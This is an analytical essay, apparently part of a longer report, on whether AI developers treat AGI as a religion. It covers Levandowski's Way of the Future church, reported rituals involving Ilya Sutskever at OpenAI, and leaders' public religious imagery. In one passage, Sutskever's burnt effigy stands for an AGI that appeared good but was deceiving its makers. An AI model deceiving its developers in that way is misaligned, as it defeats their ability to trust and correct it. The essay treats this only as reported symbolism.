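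The church's finances also suggest that it was barely active. It held $175,172 in 2017 and the same amount in 2019, a year in which it took in one dollar and spent nothing. A working congregation would normally collect donations and occasionally pay for a room, and the planned research and grants would also have cost money. The Revealer concluded that the original church existed only in "registered paperwork and article headlines".

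Levandowski's own statement is the only source for the relaunched church's "couple thousand people". When The Revealer went looking for them in late 2024, it found a Reddit group with 342 members. The group had a weekly prayer, and the one for 9 October 2024 quoted a text in which an "emergent intelligence" longs "to transcend". The moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press", and added that "it" did not mean a press team. This may be devotion or an elaborate joke. It isn't clear that Levandowski has any connection with the group. He had gone quiet about the church after the publicity of 2023, and he also declined an interview with The Revealer. No later activity by the church has come to light.

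No reporter appears to have found a member who worked at an AI laboratory. There may have been some, since people might keep such a membership quiet, but Way of the Future offers no evidence that AI researchers worship what they are building.

It is just as hard to find a technical or business decision that the church affected. The lawsuit concerned trade secrets about self-driving cars. In September 2016, shortly after Uber bought his company, Levandowski texted Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, "We're going to take over the world…one robot at a time". The Revealer treats the message as a clue to his motives, but it reads more like a founder's bravado than a statement of religious belief. Since 2018 he has run another self-driving vehicle company, Pronto. Nothing in the public record suggests that he took a risk at Google, Uber or Pronto because he expected a machine god.

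### Whether Levandowski meant it

Levandowski incorporated the church some seventeen months before Google sued, so the lawsuit can't explain why it existed. The case that it was a legal convenience rests mainly on timing, because he wrote the bylaws the day after Uber's threat. They also gave him control for life over a tax-exempt body. But the church would have been a poor tax shelter, since it held less than 0.2% of what Google had paid him and the money ended up with an unrelated charity. It also filed annual returns, which US law does not require of churches, and so gave up some of the privacy that attracts people with something to hide. It is also hard to see how a church would have helped him in a trade secrets dispute. He began closing it while he still faced prison, and revived it almost three years after the pardon, when he no longer needed protection.

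A wish for attention explains the relaunch better than the founding. By late 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and Levandowski announced the new church on a television programme about AI. He had kept the original church to himself for two years, which someone trying to provoke would be unlikely to do. The Next Web's *The case for an artificially intelligent God* (2017) remarked that he "didn't exactly choose to alert the media". Uber had fired him about four months before *Wired* found the filings, not two weeks after he took the church to the press as legal action approached, as The Revealer suggests. Levandowski has insisted that the church was neither a joke nor a marketing trick, but this is weak evidence because people who are joking or marketing say the same.

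The best evidence that Levandowski was sincere is that he kept saying much the same thing when his circumstances changed. He said it in 2017, during the lawsuit. According to Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down*, he still supported the church's mission when he dissolved it, and he returned to it in 2023. Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future* repeats a quotation from *Wired* in which an unnamed engineer and former friend remembered him as preoccupied with robots "taking over the world" in a military sense. But this friend thought that Levandowski wanted to control the world himself and saw robots as the means, which is quite different from worshipping them.

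The New Republic's *Silicon Valley’s Religious Drive* says that only Levandowski knows whether he believes he can create such a god. Keane adds that a public figure may start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse. Still, people who believe something strongly tend to make sacrifices for it, as Kurzweil does with his daily pills. Levandowski's church required some paperwork, a few hours and at most a small part of his fortune, and he let it sit idle for years.

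He probably believes that machines far more intelligent than people are coming and will end up in charge, but there is much less reason to think that he worships them. Candi Cann, a scholar of comparative religion, reached a similar view in 2017, when only the church's mission statement was available to her. She told Live Science that Way of the Future seemed less like a religion than like "a religious worldview" from which new religious practices might emerge.

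## Reported chants, a burnt effigy and a planned bunker at OpenAI

The stories about OpenAI describe people who build advanced AI taking part together in something that looked like ritual, whereas nobody has found a member of Way of the Future at an AI laboratory. All of the stories centre on Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, led its research as chief scientist and left in May 2024. He was already a prominent researcher before OpenAI, having helped to build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously.

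Nearly everything known about these scenes comes from one journalist, Karen Hao. The chant and the effigy first appeared in an article that she and Charlie Warzel wrote for *The Atlantic* in November 2023. Willison noted at the time, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, that the article drew on research for a book Hao was writing. That book, *Empire of AI*, came out in May 2025, and *The Atlantic* published the bunker story in an excerpt from it. Hao interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). Dozens of news stories have since repeated her account without independently confirming it.

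Hao is also a critic of the company. She spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and wrote a profile of it. OpenAI disliked the profile so much that it refused to talk to her for three years. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she said she calls the belief in AGI quasi-religious because there is "no scientific evidence" that anyone can build it. That claim is harder to defend now than it was when she began her reporting. Her opinion is no reason to suspect her of inventing anything, but it may have affected which parts of several hundred hours of office life she chose to describe.

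### The chant and the effigy

Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. Three employees who had worked with him told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader, and the phrase was his constant refrain. The article did not say who had witnessed the chant or how many people joined in. The chant probably happened, since a company party has many witnesses and no public denial has come to light. It is much less clear how seriously people took it, since they may have chanted out of conviction, or because they had been drinking and the chief scientist had started it.

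According to Hao's book, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a September 2022 retreat for OpenAI's technical leaders in the Sierra Nevada mountains. He had commissioned the figure from a local artist. He told his colleagues that it represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good, only to discover that it was deceiving them, and that OpenAI's duty was to destroy it.

The version in *The Atlantic* was vaguer. As Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023) relayed it, two people familiar with the event said that the figure stood for "unaligned" AI, and that burning it symbolised OpenAI's dedication to humanity's interests. These two people may not have been there and may have been repeating what others told them. They also placed the retreat "earlier this year", meaning 2023, which conflicts with the date in the book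 unless Sutskever burnt two effigies. The book is more likely to be right because Hao had another year and a half to check. The discrepancy casts little doubt on the event itself, but it shows that the first account was imprecise. Some retellings were less accurate still, and said that Sutskever made a habit of burning effigies.

### The bunker and the "rapture"

In the summer of 2023 Sutskever met a group of new researchers. According to one who was there, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and the researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that getting into it would be optional.

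Two other people told Hao that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. This supports the claim that he talked about one, but only one witness reported the wording of this particular exchange. Other accounts soon lost this distinction. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, wrote that the two others had been present for the exchange, which would make three witnesses, but Hao had not claimed this. Hetzner and Ivanova also implied more than one witness when they cited "people present at the time" for the remark about the bunker being optional.

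The researcher who described the meeting also said that Sutskever belonged to a group convinced that AGI "will bring about a rapture", adding, "Literally, a rapture."

This is weaker evidence than anything else in the story. The researcher was describing what other people believed and did not claim to share the belief. Nobody else confirmed it. Hao's published account does not report that Sutskever used the word, how large the group was, or who else belonged to it. Even "literally" is ambiguous. In evangelical Christianity, the Rapture is when Christ takes believers up from the earth. No one at OpenAI seems to have expected that, so the researcher must have meant something else, perhaps a sudden change that would carry a chosen few into a better existence, or just a very large change.

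| Report | Who vouches for it | Known response | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chant, 2022 holiday party | No named witness, though three unnamed colleagues described Sutskever's general manner | No denial found | Probably happened, mood unknown |
| Effigy, September 2022 retreat | Two unnamed people "familiar with the event", then a fuller account in Hao's book | OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider | Probably happened, first report misdated |
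| Bunker remark, summer 2023 meeting | One unnamed researcher who was present, and two others who confirmed that he often mentioned a bunker | Sutskever declined to comment to Hao, and neither he nor OpenAI answered Fortune | Good for the idea, fair for the exact words |
| Belief in a "rapture" | The same researcher, describing other people | As for the bunker remark | Weak |

Sutskever has not denied the effigy story, which is slight evidence that it is true, since a denial would have been easy. But he seldom responds to press stories, and by 2025 he was a witness in a lawsuit about OpenAI, which gave him another reason to keep quiet.

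The evidence that somebody in the industry expects a paradise is better, because Hao heard it herself. She told Democracy Now! about a researcher who called himself a "boomer", her term for those who expect AGI to bring utopia. His eyes widened as he told her, "once we get to AGI, game over. Everything becomes perfect." She asked how AGI would feed people who had no food. He was not sure, though he thought it might help the middle class. He then suggested cash payments, but could not say who would make them. Hao did not name him or his employer. His view is closer to millenarian belief than anything in the reports about Sutskever, because he expected a perfect society on earth and had given little thought to how it would come about. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025), Hao also recalls interviewing people whose voices shook with the strength of their belief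 in AGI. A shaking voice is hard to fake, which suggests they were sincere, though fear can also make a voice shake.

### Joking and seriousness

The simplest non-religious reading of "feel the AGI" is that it was an office joke. Employees made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for Slack, the company's messaging system, which people don't usually do with something they hold in awe. The phrase later became a meme among people who follow AI online.

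But the phrase was also used seriously, and the best evidence is a public statement by Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. Fortune (2024) quoted the end of Leike's farewell thread, where he told all OpenAI employees to "learn to feel the AGI." He then asked them to act with the gravity their work deserved, and said he believed they could bring about the cultural change that was needed.

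Leike was telling people who already worked on AGI that they had not yet taken in what they were doing. He used "feel the AGI" to mean believing in it emotionally as well as intellectually, and then behaving more carefully. Preachers ask the same of congregations who accept a doctrine but live as though it were false, as do doctors of patients who agree that smoking kills but keep smoking. The phrase was not always a profession of faith when people at OpenAI used it, but calling it a joke doesn't fully explain it either, because a shared joke is also a convenient way for people to say something they half believe.

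### A ritual of caution, and a bunker against governments

Sutskever's effigy fits a tradition of burning figures of what people fear or hate. The British burn effigies of Guy Fawkes every November because he tried to blow up Parliament, not because they worship him. Sutskever used the effigy to warn that an AI could seem good and turn out not to be, and a similar lesson turned Yudkowsky against his own early plans. If the burning was a religious act, the effigy stood for an AGI that was a false god, which believers had a duty to destroy.

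The scene is therefore some, though not strong, evidence against the view that quasi-religious feeling about AGI always pushes people towards recklessness. Burning a wooden figure is much easier than destroying a real system that cost a company billions of dollars and still appears to work well. OpenAI would also first have to detect the kind of deception described in the story.

According to Hao, Sutskever thought that governments would badly want a technology as powerful as AGI, and that the scientists who built it would need protection. So the bunker was meant to guard against states that might fight over AGI, or seize or kill the people who understood it, which is a more ordinary purpose than "doomsday" headlines suggest. Hao paraphrases this explanation rather than quoting it, but it makes sense of the plan, since a bunker might be some use in a war but would be little use against a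 superintelligence that wanted its occupants dead. The founders had also thought of their work in these terms from the start. In *they want (you) to believe*, an essay on Hao's book, Parry notes that Altman called OpenAI a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

The planned bunker also fits badly with the rapture. In the most popular version of that doctrine, Christ removes believers from the earth before the years of disaster, so they need no shelter. Someone who plans a bunker expects to live through the disaster on earth. The two ideas could coexist if Sutskever expected a dangerous transition followed by a paradise, but nothing in the reports shows that he had worked out such a sequence.

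The ordinary reading is in one respect more troubling. If Sutskever meant what he said, he thought releasing AGI might make the world so dangerous that his own staff would need to go underground, and he still spoke of releasing it. The bunker would have protected the scientists but not the rest of the population. This looks like a high tolerance for risk, though that depends on what he thought would happen otherwise. According to Parry, Altman had argued when he proposed OpenAI that humanity could not be stopped from developing AGI, so the only choice was who got there first. Someone who accepts that premise would expect the danger to come anyway and see the bunker as a precaution. The remark alone doesn't show whether Sutskever reasoned this way, or even that he had thought about it for long. No one has reported a site, a budget or a plan for the bunker.

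### What shared ritual could do in a small company

OpenAI had a few hundred employees in late 2022. In a group of that size, a ritual could matter even if most of those present thought it slightly silly. Durkheim defined religion by the moral community its practices create, so he would have cared less about what each engineer privately believed than about how the chanting affected the group.

The phrase "feel the AGI" could mark who belongs, since an outsider doesn't know what it means and a new employee who picks it up has learned to talk like an insider. The reports support this to some extent, because the phrase had its own emoji and Leike could use it in a message to the whole staff and expect them to understand. There is no report of anyone being left out for not using it.

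The rituals could also make doubt harder to express. If the chief scientist starts a chant, an engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away has to join in or be seen not to, and he may worry that staying silent will affect his next project. This is inference, and the little evidence available points slightly the other way. The researcher at the bunker meeting interrupted one of the most powerful people in the company to question his plan, and no one has reported any consequences. Doubters can also treat the chant as a joke and join in without committing themselves. OpenAI may not have needed pressure to get agreement. Hao told Democracy Now! that the company took up AGI when most scientists looked down on the term, and so attracted a small group of people who already believed in it.

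The remaining effect is a common purpose, which people who knew the staff have described. In Arjomand's *A Conversation with Karen Hao*, Hao compares OpenAI with Facebook, which she used to cover. She says Facebook's employees knew they worked for a business that put profit before doing the right thing, while many at OpenAI felt they were part of something purer. That feeling was stronger among those who had joined when OpenAI was still a non-profit; recent recruits tended to see it as a fast-growing start-up like any other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, gives a friendlier account in *Openness on OpenAI* but also describes a common purpose. He writes that the people he met were "dead serious about the mission of getting AI right for humankind", and that he never came across insiders laughing at those who took the talk of safety seriously. He admits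 that he mostly dealt with people who worked on safety.

Aaronson's testimony is valuable because he was there and gave it under his own name. It is hard to square with the idea that the whole thing was a cynical performance, a possibility that Parry thinks Hao's book leaves open. But earnestness about a mission is also common in hospitals and charities, and neither Aaronson nor Hao attributes it to chants or fires. Hao attributes it to the non-profit structure and to a mission that Altman, in her view, chose partly to recruit talent that Google could otherwise outbid him for.

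The rituals seem to have given Sutskever little personal influence over the staff. When he helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most employees sided with Altman. Their choice is weak evidence of their beliefs, because they also had money and loyalties at stake, but followers of a spiritual leader would probably have hesitated longer.

### Sutskever in his own words

Sutskever's on-the-record statements are less colourful than the anecdotes, but some are just as extreme. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him saying, in documentary interviews filmed between 2016 and 2019, that AI "will solve all the problems that we have today". In the same film he warned that it could also create new problems, including permanent dictatorships. He told the journalist Cade Metz it was fairly likely that data centres and power stations would cover "the entire surface of the Earth" before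 very long. In 2022 he tweeted that the largest neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and a DeepMind scientist replied that a large field of wheat might be "slightly pasta".

By 2023 Sutskever was more worried. Fortune (2023) reported that he had turned his attention to the dangers of superintelligence, which he thought might arrive within ten years. Hinton, his doctoral supervisor, told Hao that Sutskever believed AGI was imminent. This is the only claim in Hao's account of his beliefs that she attributes to a named source who knew him well.

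Sutskever's sworn statements are the most useful, since lying under oath risks prosecution. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company, and lawyers in that case questioned Sutskever in October 2025. In the published excerpts, he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be someone skilled at using power, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone who could be called a saint to get the job. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial in May 2026 that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". The radio station 97.9 WEVE reported that he added that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

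In the testimony he talks about AGI as an office that some person will hold, and about the character of the candidates, without religious fervor. He had spoken the same way in private in 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes him telling board members that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", an image taken from nuclear weapons. But lawyers had prepared him for the deposition, and nobody there was going to ask whether he expected the end of the world, so the testimony can't rule out that he did.

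He came closest to explaining his old slogan in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is very difficult to feel the AGI, even for people who work on AI. He compared it to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. People can discuss it, he said, but then they return to a life in which it isn't true. He now expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in roughly five to twenty years. Leike had also used the phrase to describe a failure of imagination, which both men thought dangerous.

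Sutskever also acted on the belief after leaving OpenAI by founding Safe Superintelligence, a company whose declared aim is to build safe superintelligence. Investors have valued it at billions of dollars, so he sacrificed little by founding it, but he could have made a fortune in AI without tying his company's name to superintelligence. He very probably believes that AI will transform the world within his lifetime, for good or ill. The only evidence that he thinks of this as a rapture is still one unnamed colleague's description.

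## What AI leaders have said in public about gods, demons and salvation

Sutskever used "feel the AGI" mostly among colleagues. Other leaders have used religious imagery in front of reporters, investors and conference audiences, and critics who call AGI a faith usually quote those remarks. Speakers compare AI to a demon to warn people about it and promise an end to disease to give them a reason to build it, and they can use "godlike" for either purpose.

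### Demons and gods

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He was answering an audience member's question about AI after an interview. Scripps News quotes the rest of the remark, in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". Silicon Republic reported that Musk also guessed AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and was increasingly inclined to want some regulation.

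Musk was mocking the man with the holy water, and the comparison works just as well for people who don't believe in demons. He ran a car company and a rocket company at the time. He also had some money in AI research, but asking for regulation would have been an odd way to promote it. Despite his warning, he helped found OpenAI the following year.

Altman's most quoted phrase comes from a November 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*. Computing's *OpenAI's Altman seeks more funding from Microsoft for AGI* reports that he described OpenAI's offerings as "channels into our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". He has also used more conventional religious language. Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* reports that in 2024 he told developers in London that he prays to be on God's side, and that his work feels like "being on the side of the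 angels". Both London remarks are about Altman's morals rather than what AI is. The remark about God's side closely follows a saying often attributed to Abraham Lincoln, and "on the side of the angels" is a common idiom for being in the right.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told AP (2025) that AI "really is godlike". He meant it as a warning. He began speaking publicly about the dangers of AI after he left Google in 2023, and he wants frightened voters to put pressure on politicians. He also told AP that religion will be "in trouble" if humans create other thinking beings, because people may stop believing that they were made in God's image. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea that he has made a religion of AI.

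Speakers can convey the same scale without mentioning a god. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, talks about "the arrival of an alien intelligence", according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025).

### An end to disease and death

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed promise of salvation, though he would object to that word. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he imagined what millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could do for biology. He thinks perhaps half or more of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Because the same few people often make these discoveries, and often years after they became possible, he infers that a shortage of talent is slowing discovery. He guesses that if AI ended that shortage, discoveries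 would come at least ten times as fast, and biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts a hundredfold speedup is possible, because experiments take time however smart the experimenter is.

From this he predicts the end of most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. People might then reach "escape velocity", where each medical advance keeps them alive until the next, and most of those alive today could live as long as they wanted, though he adds that biology may not allow this. The lifespan of 150 is the weakest part of the argument. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and suggests that AI could double it again, but he concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself.

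This is close to millenarian belief, except that Amodei doesn't expect a perfect order. He foresees a long struggle to protect democracy, admits that he has no clear answer to how people will support themselves once AI can do every job, and calls the whole essay a set of guesses. Altman's essay thanking earlier generations for their "scaffolding" is similar in mood but far less detailed. In it, he looks forward to a repaired climate and a colony in space.

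Kurzweil promises more than either of them, telling AP that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and "multiplied our own intelligence a millionfold". When AP asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", and said that his expectations affect how he lives and how he tries to influence others. Few people in the field have answered that question so plainly. The physicist Max Tegmark fears advanced AI and helped to organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He takes the power of AI very seriously and objects only to the promise of paradise. He told AP that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife".

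### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel's statements are different because he is talking about an actual figure of Christian prophecy. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and runs a venture capital firm, so he funds developers rather than building AI himself. In September 2025 he began a series of four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in a common Christian reading of the Bible, will rule the world shortly before Christ returns. The hosts, the ACTS 17 Collective, did not intend to record or publish the talks, according to USC Dornsife, but somebody recorded them and the *Washington Post* obtained the audio.

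Peter Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo reports that he gave two examples of this type, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work Thiel once funded. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, he also called such critics "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

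*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out Peter Thiel's reasoning without endorsing it. In Thiel's view, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Arc reports that he expects the final Antichrist to take the form of a one-world government. If he is right, people who want to restrain AI everywhere are preparing the way for the Antichrist, whatever they intend. AP had reported a month earlier that Thiel thought AI could itself help to bring about the Antichrist. Both claims can be true if fear of AI persuades people to accept a world government.

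Part of this argument is secular. Someone would have to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and a body strong enough to do so could become a tyranny. An atheist can weigh that danger against the danger from AI and decide that a limited treaty is worth the risk. Someone who associates such a body with the Antichrist would find it much harder to accept a treaty. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that Thiel's version of the argument is Christian at all. He told RTÉ that in it "there's a substitution of the divine by technology".

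Thiel is probably sincere. He has taken the lectures to Paris and Rome and co-written two essays on the subject for the Catholic conservative journal *First Things*, and the Rome series drew institutional pushback (Fortune, 2026). But the doctrine also suits his investments, which regulation could harm, and he understands publicity. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes him telling an audience that secrecy is "a pretty good marketing shtick". This shows that he wanted publicity for the lectures, but a sincere believer would want that too.

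The rewards for this sort of talk have also changed. *Vanity Fair*'s *Christianity Was “Borderline Illegal” in Silicon Valley. Now It’s the New Religion* (2025) quotes one source calling Christianity "borderline illegal" there, but another entrepreneur in the article says that people are now "leveraging Christianity to get closer to Peter Thiel". Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes public faith spreading from Thiel and a few other well-known figures to ordinary tech workers. This is a reason to doubt the sincerity of those who followed Thiel more than that of Thiel himself.

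Some other Christian investors treat technological progress as a moral duty. Mother Jones (2026) names Katherine Boyle of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril, and calls their message a "prosperity gospel of technology". Epstein told the magazine that this is a marriage of convenience, in which investors try to "imbue wealth with meaning". These cases show that some AI investors hold Christian beliefs that favour building it. They are poor evidence that developers worship AI, because these investors profess faith in the Christian God.

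### Leaders who reject the religious frame

Amodei dislikes hearing company leaders talk as if they had to single-handedly bring about the world after AGI, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In "Machines of Loving Grace" he calls it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", and he avoids the term AGI because he thinks it carries too much science-fiction baggage and hype. Yet in the same essay he predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears", and he ends by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". Continuations' *Machina Deus* finds "a deep longing" beneath Amodei's "veneer of rational argument".

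That criticism fits the last page of the essay better than the rest, though people without a religion might also cry at the end of childhood disease. Amodei spends much of the essay on limits to what intelligence can speed up, such as slow experiments and missing data. He rejects an instant Singularity because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he thinks copying minds into computers will probably take longer than the period he describes.

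In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei makes the same complaint about the pessimists. He warns against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way", and says that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that the label is a way to dismiss people for speaking plainly. The objection is fair, since a sober person who thought extinction likely would also call for drastic action. But Amodei also argues that those who consider doom inevitable treat a "vague conceptual argument" about the goals AI systems will have as proof.

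Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, was blunter in a March 2023 tweet quoted by Christianity Today. He wrote that he sometimes thinks much of the enthusiasm for AGI is "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Clark himself expects AI to become extremely powerful, so he was criticising only the fervour. Although this was just an impression, and a hedged one, it deserves more weight than it would from an outsider, because he knows many of the people he was describing and needs some of them to work for him.

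Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, rejects the forecast too. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the *New York Times* in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He said he was a strong atheist and added, "So I don't believe in AGI." His conclusion doesn't follow, because whether anyone can build AGI is an engineering question, and an atheist can believe it is possible. Mensch also sells models in competition with OpenAI, and gains if customers think it is chasing a fantasy. He kept to this view in February 2026, when he said warnings of extreme risk from AI were often "distraction tactics", as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* reports.

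Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that people who talk about building "one true AI" sound "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". He was promoting Meta's own AI on the podcast where he said this, so people who reject religious language need the same scrutiny as those who use it. The two groups are also easy to confuse. Labowe-Stoll says that Mensch "has stated that AI is 'about creating God'" and lists him with people who describe their own work that way, but Mensch was complaining about those people.

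### Four readings and what each predicts

A leader who calls AI a god may be sincere, selling something, sharing a joke with insiders, or just using a short word for a very powerful machine. Which of these is true should affect how the leader talks in private, over many years, and when such talk does them some harm.

| Reading | In private | Over the years | When the talk is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
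| Literal belief | At least as religious as in public | Stable, whoever is paying | The speaker carries on and makes sacrifices |
| Shorthand for great power | Plain forecasts, with the image as an abbreviation | The forecast is stable but the images change | The speaker defends the forecast and drops the image |
| Marketing | Noticeably cooler than in public | Follows the need for money, recruits or friendly laws | The speaker goes quiet |
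| Inside joke | Frequent, and people laugh | Comes and goes like slang | The speaker explains the joke |

The two best accounts of private talk appeared four days apart in May 2026, and they conflict. An essay in The Free Press on 22 May, credited to Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, describes "building God" as a running joke at Bay Area parties. "No one I have met means it literally," she writes. She says the phrase is also shorthand for the idea that future systems could become "functionally omniscient or omnipotent", which speakers want to distinguish from inventions like social media.

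On 26 May the *New York Times* quoted Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of AI systems, as saying that people talk about building a machine God "as a matter of fact" and not "ironically or in jest" (reproduced in New Savanna's *Building a machine God*, 2026). The same article quotes Jeremy Nixon, who calls AI "something analogous to the Second Coming". Nixon co-founded A.G.I. House, a San Francisco hacker house whose earliest gatherings attracted many founders and important researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

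Krishnan and Balwit disagree about whether people are joking. They may agree about what people mean, because Krishnan does not say that anyone expects a supernatural being. Nixon's explanation is also practical, since he thinks AI will do what many religions say their gods can do, such as cure disease. Neither account is neutral, because Balwit has a reason to make her colleagues sound sensible, and a reporter writing about how Silicon Valley received the pope's warnings had a reason to choose striking quotations. Krishnan and Balwit also each know only part of the industry. Together, their accounts suggest that literal belief in a supernatural AI is rare, but not that it is rare to expect a machine with godlike powers.

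They also disagree about motives. Balwit denies that AI researchers are filling a gap that religion left, and writes that they "are not building God because they miss Him". Nixon says that his generation read Richard Dawkins, gave up on religion and found something more real in AI. Clark's tweet supports Nixon, so Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Balwit, a senior colleague there, disagree about what drives people they both know. Balwit also says that most AI workers are lapsed or never had a religion, but that is consistent with both views.

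Changes in what people say over time are easier to check because old statements are still on record. Geraci told AP that twenty years ago "that fantasy, true or not, wasn't really generating a lot of money", whereas now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". Earlier statements are therefore better evidence of belief than recent ones. Kurzweil has made much the same predictions since the 1990s, when they sold books but did not attract billions of dollars in investment. Geraci does not think money explains everything. He says people are "inherently religious" and that AI may appeal to those who have given up ordinary religion.

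Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests are harder to interpret than the table suggests. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur who thinks the industry needs better defenders, told Mother Jones, "Why would you say that? Like, come on, buddy." The remark was a public relations disaster, which makes it less likely to have been marketing. But a product that might end the world is also very powerful, which may attract some investors and recruits. A warning can also be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it. Tegmark says the heads of the four big American AI companies all tell a version of the same story, that AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else".

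### "Magic intelligence in the sky"

If Altman believed literally in a heavenly mind, he would probably not call it a "product" in the same sentence. His religious vocabulary has also changed with the occasion, from the end of the world in 2015 to magic in 2023 and angels in 2024, while a person with a settled faith would probably repeat the same terms more often.

The phrase makes good sense as shorthand. The system runs in distant data centres and reaches people over the internet, an arrangement engineers already call "the cloud", and most users have no idea how it works. Altman's forecast has changed less than his imagery. In 2015 he was predicting enormous consequences, and AP quotes him saying in a more recent TED interview that humans are ceasing to be the smartest thing on the planet.

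Marketing could also explain Altman's language. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* notes that he was hoping for more money from Microsoft, which had already invested $10 billion that year. His phrase presents a collection of software as a single thing of almost unlimited value. According to RAND, he has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion, so he has at least noticed that belief is useful to a business. But marketing doesn't easily explain why he was already making extreme claims in 2015, when he had much less to sell.

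He may also have been joking. Atheists sometimes mock God as a man in the sky, and "magic intelligence in the sky" sounds like a parody of his own ambitions. But he said it to a financial newspaper read mostly by outsiders, and added, "I think that's what we're about."

Altman was probably using shorthand for something he really expects, when it helped him to raise money. The phrase alone is weak evidence that he believed it, because a salesman who believed none of it could have said the same words. Most of the evidence comes from what he said on other occasions.

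### What public words can prove

A dated forecast is better evidence of what a speaker believes than a religious image is, because a forecast can fail and make the speaker look foolish. No event could refute "magic intelligence in the sky" or Altman's "the side of the angels". Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away. He hedged both dates, but critics can still hold him to them. His call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down carried a different potential risk, since his own company would have to slow down too.

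A direct answer to a direct question, such as Kurzweil's yes to AP or Yudkowsky's no to Horgan, is also better evidence of what someone believes than a metaphor is. Either man could have been wrong about himself, but most of the famous quotations about gods and demons come from people who were talking about something else, such as regulation or a company's next product.

Public statements are therefore fairly good evidence that several leading figures expect AI to become enormously powerful, but weak evidence that any of them except Kurzweil regards it as a religion. They show almost nothing about the thousands of engineers who have never given an interview, and they leave out what leaders say only to one another. For example, the most extreme views attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page became public because other people described a private conversation with him.

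## Testimony and writings that welcome AI as humanity's successor

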